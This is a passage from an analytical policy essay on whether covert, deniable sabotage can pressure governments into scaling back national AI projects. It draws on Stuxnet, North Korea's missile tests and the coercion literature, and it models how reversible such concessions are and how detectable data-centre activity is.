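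The people who ran the Stuxnet operation seem to have reasoned the same way. One participant, whom Vićić and colleagues quote, said they wanted to make it last as long as possible. After wholesale destruction, the participant said, the Iranians could generally work out what had happened, and it wouldn't look like incompetence.

### What the Iranians believed about Stuxnet

Stuxnet attacked the centrifuges at Natanz, which spin uranium gas at very high speed to enrich it. *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010) reports that one attack sequence sped the centrifuges up for 15 minutes, to about the limit their rotors could withstand. The sequence then waited about 27 days before slowing them down for 50 minutes. It also shut off the warnings that should have alerted the operators.

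The main account of how the Iranians reacted is Sanger's (2012) *New York Times* article *Obama Order Sped Up Wave of Cyberattacks Against Iran*, which is based on interviews with anonymous American, European and Israeli officials. They described a joint American and Israeli operation, code-named Olympic Games. When centrifuges began spinning out of control in 2008, intercepted communications showed that the Iranians were mystified. No two attacks were exactly alike, and the worm sent the control room recordings of normal operations while the machines were breaking. A participant said the failures were meant to make the Iranians feel stupid, "which is what happened". The plant's managers dismissed staff and eventually posted people inside to report by radio what they saw.

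They could plausibly blame themselves. In January 2007, before the worm did any damage, the Mail & Guardian's *Iran's nuclear plans in chaos* (2007) described a program with constant technical problems. Officials close to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, told Albright and colleagues that up to 10% of these centrifuges could fail in a year without sabotage.

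But the Iranians did not rule out sabotage. Sanger also reports that when a few centrifuges failed, the operators shut down whole groups of 164 and checked every machine for sabotage. They had good reason to, because the CIA had been slipping faulty parts into Iran's supplies for years. The Jerusalem Post's *US sabotaging Iran nukes* reports that after an explosion destroyed 50 centrifuges, the head of Iran's nuclear agency said in January 2007 that someone had "manipulated" equipment at Natanz. Iran therefore knew that its enemies tampered with hardware, but it probably didn't expect software that could wreck the machines and fake the readings, so p in the model was somewhere in the middle.

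The dismissals at Natanz are also ambiguous, because Sanger's officials don't say whether the reason was incompetence or disloyalty. Rovner, Cormac and Maschmeyer (2025), in *Sand in the gears*, argue that the psychological effects of sabotage can matter more than the physical ones, because colleagues start to question one another's competence and loyalty. A manager who fires an engineer for incompetence believes the project is in trouble, but one who fires an engineer for disloyalty suspects an enemy and may expect the project to go better once the traitor has left.

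Nearly all of this evidence comes from the attackers, who had an interest in saying their plan worked. *The technopolitics of cybersecurity* (Aanonsen, 2025) describes the record of the operation as opaque and selective, and identifies Sanger's 2012 book as one of the few sources available. Vićić and colleagues also rely on Sanger for the dismissals. The evidence also concerns engineers and plant managers, so it doesn't establish that Iran's leaders, who would have had to make any concession, ever concluded that enrichment was likely to fail.

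### What Iran said and did

IAEA inspectors' figures show that the plant was having trouble. Albright and colleagues report that 12 of the 18 groups of centrifuges in one section were enriching uranium in June 2009, but only six were by November. By early 2010 Iran had disconnected 11 of the 18, and it replaced about 1,000 centrifuges that winter. The officials Sanger cites, however, said that the worm knocked out almost 1,000 centrifuges in the summer of 2010. Either Iran suffered two similar losses or one of these accounts has the timing wrong.

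Even so, enriched uranium production rose significantly that winter. Albright and colleagues note that output was still well below the machines' design capacity, so Stuxnet may have prevented a larger increase. By November 5, 2010, Iran had 4,816 centrifuges enriching, up from 3,772 in the previous reporting period, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *IAEA Iran Safeguards Report* (2010).

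Iran's public account changed over time. Sanger writes that it first denied that Stuxnet had hit its enrichment facilities. On November 23, 2010, the head of its nuclear agency, Ali Akbar Salehi, said that a virus had reached the nuclear sites but that vigilant staff had stopped it from harming the equipment. Six days later, President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad said that enemies had caused problems for "a limited number of our centrifuges". According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Iran says nuclear sites affected by Stuxnet virus*, this was Iran's first admission that malicious software had affected the centrifuges. Until then, RFE/RL reported, officials had insisted that enrichment was continuing without pause, although the IAEA had recorded a one-day outage that month.

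Iran hid the technical problems in its nuclear program and kept installing centrifuges. Its officials were protecting the program's reputation rather than using its failures as an excuse to stop. A government that had privately lost faith in its engineers could have announced a redesign or a delay, and few people would have been surprised.

Experts disagree about how much time Iran lost. Sanger reports that the Obama administration's internal estimates put the delay at 18 months to two years, but that some experts inside and outside the government were skeptical. Barzashka (2013), in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?*, finds the evidence of damage circumstantial and argues that the 2009 version of the worm may have helped Iran on balance. In an interview for WGBH's *Obama's Secret Wars Against America's Threats* (2012), Sanger said nobody will ever know whether Iran would otherwise have built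 much better centrifuges. That is a fair point about delay, but it doesn't support the claim that Iran was giving up, because according to the Cato Institute's *Cyberwar on Iran Won't Work. Here's Why*, Iran's stockpile of low-enriched uranium grew from 839 kilograms in 2008 to 8,271 in 2013.

### Stuxnet and the nuclear talks

Iran eventually made a large concession under the 2015 Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, giving up most of its enriched uranium and dismantling much of its nuclear infrastructure in exchange for relief from sanctions. Vićić and colleagues suggest that Stuxnet helped bring this about. They write that Iran had little interest in negotiating limits on its program before 2007, but seems to have become more receptive after the operation began. By late 2010, secret talks with the Obama administration were developing into a regular back channel. The researchers acknowledge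 that it is impossible to know whether the talks would have happened anyway.

The timing fits this view, but other pressures on Iran were growing during the same years. The 2016 New York Times article *Diplomacy and Sanctions, Yes. Left Unspoken on Iran?* reports that sanctions cut Iran's oil shipments by more than half. According to Israel's former defense minister, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu nearly ordered an attack three times. Either the sanctions or the threat of attack could explain why Iran negotiated, even if its leaders had not lost confidence in their engineers.

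The model also predicts that the effect of deception should fade once the target discovers it. Iran knew about Stuxnet by the end of 2010, but it signed the agreement almost five years later. Vićić and colleagues reply that the negotiations had their own momentum by then. This is possible, but momentum isn't part of their model, and Iran was enriching more uranium every year while that momentum was supposedly building.

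Several of Barack Obama's aides also believed that sabotage had helped, but for a different reason. The New York Times reports that the sabotage convinced the Iranian elite that the United States and Israel were deep inside their program and had recruited some of the people working there. Leaders who conclude this know they are under attack, and they may give up because they expect their enemies to wreck whatever they build. This is closer to ordinary coercion than to self-doubt. According to a review in Lawfare, the political scientist Jon Lindsay argues that the United States used the operation to dissuade Israel from starting a preventive war, while also encouraging Iran to negotiate.

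The claim that Iranian self-doubt led to the talks is therefore unproven. Proving it would require records of what Iran's leaders thought of their program's chances between 2008 and 2010, and no such records seem to be public. Iran also made its concession openly, in a published agreement, and received sanctions relief in return.

### Natanz in 2020 and 2021

After 2010, Iran had good reason to suspect sabotage whenever something broke. Under the model, Iran would correct for possible sabotage, and hidden attacks would lose their effect. DW's *Iran suggests sabotage at IAEA* reported that by September 2012 Iranian officials were alleging sabotage inside the IAEA itself.

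In July 2020 an explosion and fire destroyed about three-quarters of a newly opened centrifuge assembly plant at Natanz, according to The Intercept's *Israel May Have Destroyed Iranian Centrifuges Simply by Cutting Power* (2021). Vićić and colleagues write that Iran immediately accused Israel, whose defense minister replied that not every event in Iran was necessarily Israel's doing. But Iranian officials did not all respond this way. Iran Times (2020) reported that the Supreme National Security Council said only that the damage was "limited", and that the nuclear agency said it would not delay operations.

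On April 11, 2021, another explosion cut the power at Natanz, hours after Iran had started up new advanced centrifuges. The nuclear agency's spokesman first reported an "accident" (Punja, *Power failure disrupts Iranian uranium enrichment activity at Natanz, sabotage suspected*). But Salehi, who again headed the agency, called it sabotage the same day (The National, *Iran's underground nuclear lab hit by power cut after new centrifuge installed*).

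Iran was then negotiating over a new nuclear deal. Its foreign minister, Mohammad Javad Zarif, told lawmakers that the attack would strengthen Iran's position because it could now fill Natanz with machines that had several times the capacity of the old ones. According to Iran Times (2021), President Hassan Rouhani presented the better centrifuges as a response to the bombing and announced that Iran would raise its uranium enrichment from 20% to 60%, which is close to weapons grade.

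Vićić and colleagues contrast this defiance with the self-blame of the Stuxnet years and treat the contrast as support for their model, but the support is weak because the two kinds of attack were so different. Stuxnet imitated a flaw in the machines, while an explosion in a control room or an assembly plant is little evidence of whether Iran's engineers can build centrifuges. Even if Iran had suspected no sabotage in 2021, it might still not have concluded that it couldn't enrich uranium.

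A simpler explanation for the defiance is that once officials had publicly blamed an enemy, a cutback would have looked like surrender. Enriching to 60% also gave Iran something valuable to trade. The incidents still show how hard it is to get a concession from an attack that the target recognizes and denounces. The open strikes of 2025 did far more physical damage, but Vićić and colleagues note that they too seem to have left Iran no more willing to bargain.

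### North Korea's missiles

The other case that Vićić and colleagues discuss may not have happened. After Stuxnet, reports described an American program to make North Korean missiles fail by interfering with their supply chains and control systems before launch. Only one of the first eight tests succeeded, but bad engineering could also explain the failures. Intelligence officials and outside experts disagree strongly about whether the United States seriously attempted such sabotage.

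If the United States did sabotage North Korea's missile program, North Korea reacted much as the model predicts a suspicious target would. After one failure, its leader, Kim Jong-un, reportedly ordered an investigation into whether the Americans were responsible and had his officials look for spies. He built his missile scientists luxury apartments instead of firing them, held galas in their honor and gave at least one of them a piggyback ride. The program continued and now appears to be mass-producing intermediate-range missiles.

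One would also expect North Korea to behave this way if nobody had sabotaged anything. Early rockets often fail, and a leader who badly wants missiles has good reason to encourage the people building them. The case is consistent with the model but is only weak evidence for it.

The formula from Vićić and colleagues implies that deception has less effect on a government that values the project very highly, although they suggest it may be particularly useful against such a target because it will put up with almost any sanctions. If the harm from sanctions equals only 5% of the value of success, then without hidden attacks the target abandons a project when its chance of success is below 0.05. With p at 0.5 and γ at 1, an attack raises this cutoff to about 0.07, so the target still carries on unless success is very unlikely. The same attack raised the cutoff by 10 percentage points in the first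 example, where the harm from sanctions equaled 30% of the value of success. A government that expects superintelligence to decide its survival would be more like North Korea than like the target in that example.

### Deceiving an AI program

In the model, a target never gives up if continuing costs it nothing, however bad its results look, because even a small chance of success is better than none. The coercing state therefore needs the target to face some cost that it can avoid by quitting. Vićić and colleagues say that this cost need not come from sanctions. In an AI project, the bill for chips and electricity might be large enough. But a cabinet that is only trying to save money may move the same engineers to a different and equally dangerous kind of AI. If the coercing state imposes sanctions or export controls with a stated demand, the cabinet knows what it has to give up. Rovner and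 colleagues reach a similar conclusion about sabotage in general. They find that it is limited by itself but can make other policies more effective.

However, an open demand also makes the coercing state a suspect. In the hypothetical case, training starts to fail within months of the ambassador's visit, and the cabinet would very likely see a connection. The coercing state has to make its wishes clear enough to direct the target's decision without becoming the obvious explanation for the failures.

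Any government running a large AI project today has also heard of Stuxnet. *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends making the readiness to sabotage common knowledge. This may help deterrence, but in this model it pushes p toward 0, where hidden attacks gain nothing and stopping them would be too damaging for either side. It could also make governments too reluctant to give up a project. If the project really is failing, engineers who don't want to lose it can blame the rival, and a cabinet that has been told to expect sabotage may well believe them.

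AI developers may have better ways than the Iranians did to find out why their project is failing. They can rerun part of a training run on separate computers to see whether the fault recurs. This would expose tampering with the original machines, but not with the data or code if the engineers copied those across. They can also compare their results with those of other developers using similar methods. If the other developers' models keep improving, a cabinet has reason to doubt that the approach is at fault.

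If the deception does work, the concession is quite secure at first, because leaders who think the project was a mistake have no secret plan to restart it. But their belief is false, and they can discover this even if the coercing state never chooses to reveal it. The United States and Israel tried hard to keep Stuxnet hidden, and even programmed it to delete itself in 2012. Sanger reports that a coding error let it spread from an engineer's computer to the internet in the summer of 2010.

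Suppose a cabinet has abandoned a project with a 35% chance of success because sabotage made the chance look like 17.5%, which is below the original model's cutoff when p is 0.5. When the cabinet learns of the sabotage, it will see that the project was worth continuing even under the sanctions, and it will have a new grievance against the rival. Some of its engineers may have taken other jobs by then, which would slow a restart but probably not prevent one.

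## The view that unclaimed pressure does not persuade

Skeptics of unacknowledged coercion doubt that leaders would ever need a cover story for giving in, because an unclaimed attack is a poor way to make a demand. The victim may not know what the attacker wants, may read the denial as timidity, and may see no reason to expect the attacks to stop if it complies. A leader who yields anyway also has to worry about what happens if the coercion is exposed.

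Most of this skepticism comes from research on cyberattacks, which are easy to deny and have a poor record of changing governments' minds.

### Not knowing what to give up

Borghard and Lonergan's *The Logic of Coercion in Cyberspace* (2017) argues that such coercion "requires attribution to be effective". A government can hardly do what an attacker wants if it doesn't know who the attacker is. It also needs a fairly precise demand, since, as the Elcano Royal Institute's *Coercion and Cyberspace* points out, the target has to know what to change and by when.

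A cabinet cannot tell from a failed training run what the rival wants. The rival might want a smaller model, an end to military uses, a ban on automating AI research, or just a year to catch up. A cabinet that guesses wrong could give up half its project and still face sabotage over the other half.

In a study for RAND, Hodgson, Ma and colleagues (2019) find that states using cyber operations to coerce others often deny responsibility, hide behind proxies and make no clear demands, so their victims have to guess what they want. They think such coercion is unlikely to succeed but expect states to keep trying it.

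Governments can misread even a dramatic act by a known government. In October 1973, during the Yom Kippur War, the Nixon administration put American forces worldwide on high alert to show the Soviet Union its resolve. Azusa Katagiri and Eric Min recount in *The Credibility of Public and Private Signals* that many Soviet leaders thought the alert was meant to distract Americans from Watergate. A broken computer cluster is less dramatic than a nuclear alert, and a cabinet can certainly misread it if no government claims responsibility.

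The obvious remedy is to send a private message as well. Neuman and Poznansky (2016), in *Swaggering in Cyberspace*, suggest that a coercing state tell the target's leaders what it wants and show them a serious flaw in their systems, without exploiting it. Because the target can then fix the flaw, the coercing state has given up an expensive weapon, which suggests that it is serious and has others. Outsiders see none of this, so the leaders can still save face. Neuman and Poznansky admit that the target might misunderstand the gesture.

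A state that prefers actual sabotage can keep the demand separate from the attack, as the rival in the hypothetical case did. This keeps the sabotage deniable, but the cabinet has to work out for itself that the attack and the demand are connected.

Blagden (2020), in *Deterring Cyber Coercion*, thinks that victims can usually work out who is likely to be behind an unclaimed attack. An attacker who wants a change in behavior has to reveal what change it wants, and few governments will both want that change and have the skill to carry out the attack. Iran didn't need advanced forensics to suspect the United States and Israel of Stuxnet. Blagden is writing about retaliation, and argues that a victim who can't tell which of several suspects is guilty can still hit an interest they all share. The same reasoning applies to giving in. If every plausible suspect wants the AI project halved, the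 cabinet can halve it without knowing which one was responsible.

This only partly answers Borghard and Lonergan, because Blagden assumes the attacker has made its wishes identifiable, and the RAND study suggests many attackers don't. Suspects may also want different things. One might be satisfied if half the project were stopped, while another might want all of it stopped.

When there are few suspects, a cabinet can understand the pressure more easily, but the public can probably notice it more easily too, because newspapers can draw up the same short list. That makes it harder for a leader to yield quietly. When the USS *Maine* sank off Cuba in 1898, it was unclear whether Spain was responsible, but "Remember the Maine" still became a rallying cry for war. Pischedda and Cheon's *The Limits of Plausible Deniability in Ukraine and Beyond* cites this as evidence that an unclaimed act can engage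 a country's honor even when nobody has proved who did it.

### What moved the White House over Berlin

Whether a private message would persuade is partly an empirical question, and Katagiri and Min have the most systematic evidence on it. They collected 3,977 State Department documents, mostly cables reporting private exchanges with Soviet officials, and 10,715 translations of Soviet public statements from the Berlin crisis. They also collected 3,726 White House documents that recorded how American officials interpreted these exchanges and statements.

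They split these documents into almost 37,000 passages of about 300 words and classified some 1,900 by hand. They looked for signs in the diplomatic documents that the Soviet Union was willing to use force over Berlin, and for signs in the White House documents that officials believed it was. They then trained a statistical model to classify the rest. They also searched *The New York Times* for Soviet actions and found 91 hostile military events, 81 of which involved stopping or detaining Western convoys and transports. The others included nuclear and missile tests and the building of the Berlin Wall.

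Finally, they tested whether the White House worried more in weeks with more threats or hostile acts. The table gives the estimated effect of one additional signal on the number of White House documents expressing belief in Soviet resolve. The ranges cover estimates with and without controls for other events. The statements are by high-ranking officials.

| Signal | Immediate increase | Long-run increase |
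|---|---|---|
| Hostile action | 4.5–5.8% | 11.6–14.9% |
| Private threat | 2.1–3.3% | 5.4–8.4% |
| Public threat | 0.7–1.1% | 1.8–2.8% |

The effect of public threats was too small to distinguish from zero. Katagiri and Min argue that officials discount public statements because governments make them constantly and to several audiences at once. Private messages are rarer and have one intended reader.

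These results are less helpful on whether sabotage would add anything to a private message. Actions had the largest effect, but all 91 of them were open, so officials in Washington knew the convoys had been stopped deliberately. The study therefore can't establish that a denied attack would impress a government as much as an admitted one. It also measures whether officials believed the Soviet Union was determined, not whether they did what it wanted, and the United States stayed in West Berlin.

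### Whether denial looks weak

Pischedda and Cheon argue that a target may see an unclaimed attack as a sign of weak resolve. If a state denies an attack to avoid retaliation and condemnation, the target can infer that the state is unwilling to face either. A government that won't admit to breaking some computers seems unlikely to bomb a data center. The target may conclude that it has already seen the worst and decide to hold out. In Pischedda and Cheon's survey experiment, denial made respondents less willing to comply.

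How much this matters depends on what the coercing state is threatening. If it threatens war, its denial of responsibility for the sabotage suggests that it may not follow through. But if it threatens only more sabotage, the low risk makes the threat more believable, because a state that can wreck training runs with little danger to itself has every reason to continue. The cabinet must then decide whether it can tolerate further sabotage.

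Abecassis objected to MAIM on the grounds that sabotage only delays a project. Neuman and Poznansky concede that cyberattacks probably can't win large concessions, since the United States would not give up Hawaii to avoid a blackout. A government that thinks superintelligence will decide its survival would see giving up its AI project as closer to giving up Hawaii than to yielding in an ordinary trade dispute. So the threat that denial makes credible is probably too mild to make it comply, and denial undermines any threat severe enough to do so.

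The rival could get around this by privately mentioning harsher measures, as Roosevelt did over Alaska. It could also choose sabotage that visibly takes a lot of effort and resources. If an operation took years and used up several secret routes into the target's systems, the intelligence officers who investigated it would see how much had gone into it, even if the government behind it denied everything.

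### No credible promise to stop

Coercion requires a promise as well as a threat. In Schelling's example, "one more step and I shoot" works only if the person also believes that stopping will prevent the shot. Pischedda and Cheon suggest that unclaimed attacks make this promise hard to believe, because a state that lies about the attack may also lie about ending it. An even more basic difficulty is that a state can't openly promise to stop attacks it denies making.

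This can be added to the earlier inequality. Let q be the probability that the attacks continue even if the target complies. The target gives way when

(p − q) × L > V + A

In the earlier example, the vulnerable cabinet yielded to secret pressure because a 60% chance of losing 100 was worse than the 55 it would lose by complying. That assumed complying would make it completely safe. If the cabinet thinks there is even a 10% chance that the attacks will continue anyway, complying reduces its expected loss from attacks by only 50, so it refuses. It complies only if q, the chance that the attacks continue, is below 5%.

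However, open coercion has the same problem. *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* argues that this is a large part of why the United States so often fails to coerce much weaker countries. The United States made its demands openly to both Iraq and Libya. Saddam Hussein had little reason to comply in 2002 and 2003 if he expected the Bush administration to remove him regardless. Muammar al-Gadhafi got assurances against regime change before dismantling Libya's nuclear program, but the United States intervened against him in 2011.

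Cebul and colleagues also ran a survey experiment in which Americans considered a hypothetical dispute with China. Describing China as more powerful made its threats more believable but its assurances less so. A history of restraint toward countries that had complied made the assurances more believable.

Secrecy is a handicap here, because a state can't point to a record of ending attacks that it denies having made. Other governments may never learn that it kept its word. But its current victim can learn something by watching whether training runs still fail after a cutback. Suppose an ordinary training run fails one time in five and a sabotaged run fails three times in five. A cabinet that starts out thinking the sabotage is 50% likely to continue should lower that estimate to 11% after three successful runs in a row and to 3% after five.

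A cabinet sees this evidence only after it has made the concession, so the evidence can persuade it to keep complying but not to start. A cabinet that could restart its program quickly might risk conceding to see what happens. This is a problem for the rival because the concessions it can get most easily are also the easiest to reverse.

### The cost of being found out

A leader who yields openly can at least argue for the decision, share the blame with the legislature and perhaps get something in return. One who yields secretly and is found out has also lied about it. Opponents who might have accepted a difficult compromise with a dangerous rival will probably be less forgiving of a fake budget review.

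If the cabinet called the cutback to its AI program a safety pause, exposure of the coercion will also discredit its next safety pause, even if that one is genuine. The researchers who defended the decision in good faith will have reason to be angry too.

Suppose exposure would add 40 to the vulnerable cabinet's audience cost, for a total of 45, compared with 30 for yielding to an open demand. Yielding secretly still has the lower expected audience cost unless the chance of exposure exceeds 62.5%. But the cabinet can also refuse, and yielding secretly was better than refusing by only 5, an advantage that a 12.5% chance of exposure eliminates. The risk of later exposure is therefore a rather weak argument for yielding openly and a much stronger one for not yielding at all. The example was built to have a thin margin, but any leader who is nearly indifferent between yielding secretly and refusing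 is in a similar position.

Many leaders will discount this risk because archives open slowly, and they may be retired or dead by the time the concession is exposed. The rival also has reason to stay silent, since revealing the concession would mean admitting the sabotage and inviting retaliation.

But the rival also now knows a secret that could bring down the leader. It could threaten to leak the secret unless the leader continues the cutback or agrees to something else. Such blackmail might make a concession last longer, but a leader who foresees it has another reason to refuse at the start, and may prefer fighting the rival openly to depending on it in secret.

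### How often cyber operations win concessions

Brandon Valeriano, Benjamin Jensen and Ryan Maness compiled a dataset of cyber operations between rival states. A Comment Central review of their book *Cyber Strategy* quotes their finding that 5.7% of 192 episodes, or 11 cases, led to an observable concession.

The reviewer calls the statement misleading, and it does need qualifying, because many cyber operations aren't attempts to win concessions. In a later version of the dataset, covering 2000 to 2016, 54% of major operations were espionage and only 13% were in the category closest to sabotage, according to a Cato Institute paper by the dataset's creators. The success rate among serious attempts at coercion could therefore be noticeably higher than 5.7%.

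The word "observable" matters even more, because if a government shelved a weapons project after a cyberattack and blamed the budget, researchers working from public sources would probably count the attack as a failure. The figure is decent evidence that cyber operations rarely produce open concessions, but it can't show how often they produce hidden ones. Believers in face-saving compliance can't assume that the missing cases exist, either.

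Lonergan and Poznansky add in *Are We Asking Too Much of Cyber?* (2023) that cyber coercion should be compared with other kinds of coercion, which also tend to fail. Cebul and colleagues cite a study of 15 prominent American attempts at coercive diplomacy that found no complete successes. By that comparison, unclaimed attacks may be only somewhat worse than other kinds of coercion.

One well-known operation arguably did work. In 2014 hackers whom the FBI linked to North Korea attacked Sony Pictures over *The Interview*, a comedy about assassinating Kim Jong-un. Sony canceled the film's release, then allowed a smaller one within a week. *On Cyber Coercion* (Sharp 2017) treats this as a success for North Korea, which denied involvement. The common objection that Sony isn't a state matters less for AI, where companies run many of the largest projects and a rival might pressure one of them directly.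 But the hackers had made clear which film they objected to, and Sony backed down publicly, so the case shows denial and compliance together without any saving of face.

Officials seem to consider cyber coercion more effective than scholars do. Columbia SIPA's *Professor Erica Lonergan Awarded the 2025 Amos Perlmutter Prize* (2026) summarizes Lonergan's finding that American practitioners remain optimistic about using cyber coercion and tend to overestimate what adversaries can achieve with it. If a target's officials make the same mistake, they may give in to threats that a political scientist would advise them to ignore.

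### What the cabinet would have to know

Some of these objections disappear if the leaders never realize that anyone attacked them. A cabinet that blames its engineers for the failures can't think its attacker is timid, because it doesn't think it has one. It needs no promise that the attacks will stop, and it has no surrender to hide. If the truth emerges later, the cabinet will look foolish rather than dishonest. But because the rival never said what it wanted, the cabinet may still cut the wrong part of the project.

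Halving the project counts as compliance only if the cabinet believes that somebody caused the summer's failures and that the cut would make further failures less likely, and makes the cut for that reason. If it would have made the same cut after accidental failures, the rival got what it wanted without persuading anyone.

The cabinet doesn't need proof of who was responsible. The 60% chance of attack in the earlier example might come from a 75% chance that the rival was responsible and an 80% chance that, if so, it would continue. But a few analysts' doubts could lead the intelligence services to lower the first figure to 65%. The chance of attack would then fall to 52%, and the cabinet would refuse.

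A third country might also sabotage the project and make the rival look responsible, hoping to start a fight between them. Blagden suggests that a wrongly suspected state can show its innocence by giving up the benefits of the attack. Here the rival could pause its own AI project until the sabotaged one recovered, but a government that thinks it is in a race would find that hard to accept.

The demand the ambassador brought to the cabinet was vague. The rival wants the project "scaled back", which could mean by a tenth or by nine-tenths, and it set no deadline. The foreign minister could invite the ambassador back and ask whether halving the project would be enough. Asking whether the failures would then stop is harder, because the ambassador can't promise an end to something the rival denies doing. The ambassador could, however, express confidence that a smaller project would have fewer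 failures.

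## The view that unannounced concessions are easily undone

Leaders who can shrink an AI project without the public noticing that they gave in can later restart it just as quietly. This may be the most serious objection to quiet concessions, because it applies even when the pressure has worked. Secrecy spares the target's leaders embarrassment that would have made it harder for them to change course later.

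### Secrecy works in both directions

In Fearon's model, leaders who take a public position suffer for abandoning it. The same reasoning applies to promises. If a prime minister signs an agreement to halve an AI project and then restarts it, the opposition can attack the broken promise, and other governments become warier of signing anything else. If the prime minister had only announced a tighter budget, few people would care when it was loosened the next year.

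Let B be the penalty for breaking a public promise. In the earlier example, secrecy cut the vulnerable cabinet's penalty for yielding from 30 to 5. If B is also 30, secrecy probably cuts it by about as much. The rival then gets a concession that the cabinet would have refused to make openly, but the cabinet faces a much smaller penalty for reversing it.

The rival also has fewer ways to object. When a government breaks an open agreement, the other side can protest, ask for an inspection, rally its allies or impose sanctions, and it will usually try some of these before using force. A rival that denies the sabotage can't publicly accuse the target of ending a concession without explaining why the target made one. It can send the ambassador back for another private talk. If that fails, it has to attack again or accept the project.

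The rival may not even be sure that anything has changed. Nobody wrote down what the cabinet would stop doing, so the rival has to compare the project now with its guess of what the project looked like after the cutback. Abecassis warns of "salami slicing", in which a state advances in steps so small that none of them clearly crosses a line. When a concession is unannounced, the only line is the rival's own estimate of where the project stopped.

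The few people who know about the concession may also be the ones who most want to reverse it. Ministers and intelligence chiefs who have seen evidence of sabotage are likely to resent it, and no public promise prevents them from reversing the concession. A new government might also restart the project out of ignorance. To a prime minister who finds half the chips idle and only budget reasons on file, restarting them would look like an easy decision. The intelligence services would presumably warn the new government, but they would be describing a threat that no foreign government has ever admitted making.

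The cover story can provide a little of the commitment that an unannounced concession lacks. A cabinet that limited its project by passing a law would have to repeal the law to lift the limit, which takes time and attracts attention.

### When it pays to resume

The cabinet gave in because it feared further attacks, and it may go on fearing them. Let w be the value to the cabinet of a month's work on what it gave up, D the detection lag in months, r the chance that the rival attacks again once it notices, and L the harm from that attack. Quietly resuming pays when

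w × D > r × L

Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a month's work is worth 5 and an attack would do 100 of harm. If the cabinet still thinks an attack is 60% likely, it needs more than 12 months of unnoticed work to make resuming worthwhile. But the rival may since have lost its access to the cabinet's computers or become busy with another crisis. If the chance of an attack has fallen to 30%, anything over six months is enough.

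Restart time matters most when outsiders can see the preparations. A rival that spots construction crews can react before training begins, so the months spent rebuilding reduce the time left for unnoticed work. The table gives the cabinet's expected gain or loss from resuming when the chance of attack is 30%, with the rival's delay counted from the start of preparations.

| Restart time | Rival notices after 3 months | Rival notices after 8 months | Rival notices after 12 months |
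|---|---|---|---|
| A few days | −15 | +10 | +30 |
| 3 months | −30 | −5 | +15 |
| 9 months | −30 | −30 | −15 |

The losses of 30 are somewhat pessimistic, because if the rival caught the cabinet still rebuilding, the cabinet could stop in time to avoid an attack. The condition also makes resuming look less attractive than it is, because it ignores any work the cabinet gets done after the rival notices, and an attack on a data center doesn't erase what the engineers have learned.

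It also assumes that every month is worth the same. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) combined the results of 38 tests of AI models into one scale and concluded that several leading developers were probably only a few months apart. In a race that close, a few months of unnoticed work could change who is ahead. If a month's work is worth 20 instead of 5, the cabinet needs only six weeks of work to justify a 30% chance of attack.

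### How quickly a government could restart

Some ways of cutting back an AI project are much easier to reverse than others. The restart times below are rough guesses that assume the government still has its engineers and electricity supply.

| Cutback | Likely restart time | What an outsider could observe |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing a training run | Hours to days | Very little, if the chips do other work |
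| Reassigning staff | Weeks, or longer if people have left | Changes in hiring, publications and job titles |
| Idling chips | Days | Lower power use and less heat from the site |
| Deleting model weights | Weeks to months | Almost nothing |
| Dismantling or exporting hardware | Months to years | Removal of equipment, and its arrival elsewhere |

Developers save copies of a model as they train it. Abecassis points out that this limits the damage from sabotage, because they can go back to the last good copy. The saved copies also make a pause very easy to end.

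Staff take longer to bring back, particularly if they have found other employers. But those who have moved to another team in the same building still know how to do their old jobs.

Even deleting a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, may be reversible, because nobody can prove that no copies remain. If the deletion is genuine, the loss still shrinks as training becomes more efficient. Ho and colleagues' central estimate is that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls about sixfold each year. At that rate, a government that deleted a model could replace it a year later with roughly a sixth of the original computation.

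Giving up hardware is the most durable cutback. TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, and only three companies make the memory that AI chips need (Koopmanschap and Barten, *How to Catch a GPU*, 2026). A government that had sold its chips would have to buy new ones from these few suppliers, whose sales foreign intelligence services presumably watch closely. It would also have to compete with companies and governments that the Carnegie Endowment (2026) expects to spend almost $1 trillion on data centers this year.

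The coercing state wants durable cutbacks, but these are the hardest to disguise. A cabinet can pause a training run without telling anyone, but if it ships thousands of scarce chips abroad, it will have to explain why. An unconvincing explanation could cause the embarrassment that secrecy was supposed to avoid.

Idling an entire site is a middle case. The chips can be running again within days, but if the rival would notice within a month, the cabinet gains only 5 by resuming and risks losing 30. A cutback that is easy to reverse may therefore last if outsiders can see whether it is still in effect. How well they can see this depends on the kind of cutback and the size of the site.

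### What outsiders can see

Large AI data centers are easy to detect. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* explains that their cooling equipment shows up clearly in satellite images, which analysts can combine with building permits and hardware specifications to estimate a site's capacity quite closely. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, assumes that intelligence agencies probably already know where the large sites are.

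Smaller sites are harder to detect by satellite. Koopmanschap and Barten put the limit of reliable detection at about 10 megawatts of power, enough for some 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips. One automated classifier found every data center above that size in its test sample and missed all four below it. Smaller sites look much like other commercial buildings, and there are many more of them to check. The researchers acknowledge that the 10-megawatt figure comes from a single analysis of public data and that intelligence agencies may do better.

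Finding a building is also much easier than finding out what happens inside. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI's warning that even a perfect analysis of a data center may not reveal who uses it or how much they use it. This is a serious problem for the coercing state because the easiest way to cut back an AI project is to leave the buildings as they are and use the chips for something else.

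Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, show how large such a change could be. In their example, a company cuts the share of its computing power used to develop more capable AI from 64% to 19% and raises the share used to serve customers from 19% to 51%. A satellite image would probably show the same buildings and cooling equipment before and after the change, and also if the company later switched back.

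Better instruments might help. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a way to detect training from a site's electricity use. During training, thousands of chips compute together and then pause to exchange results about once a second, so their power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. The power use of chips answering users' questions has no such rhythm. On simulated data, the method detected at least 96% of training runs when the operator wasn't trying to hide them, with false alarms in 1% of cases. Nobody has tried it on a real facility of this kind.

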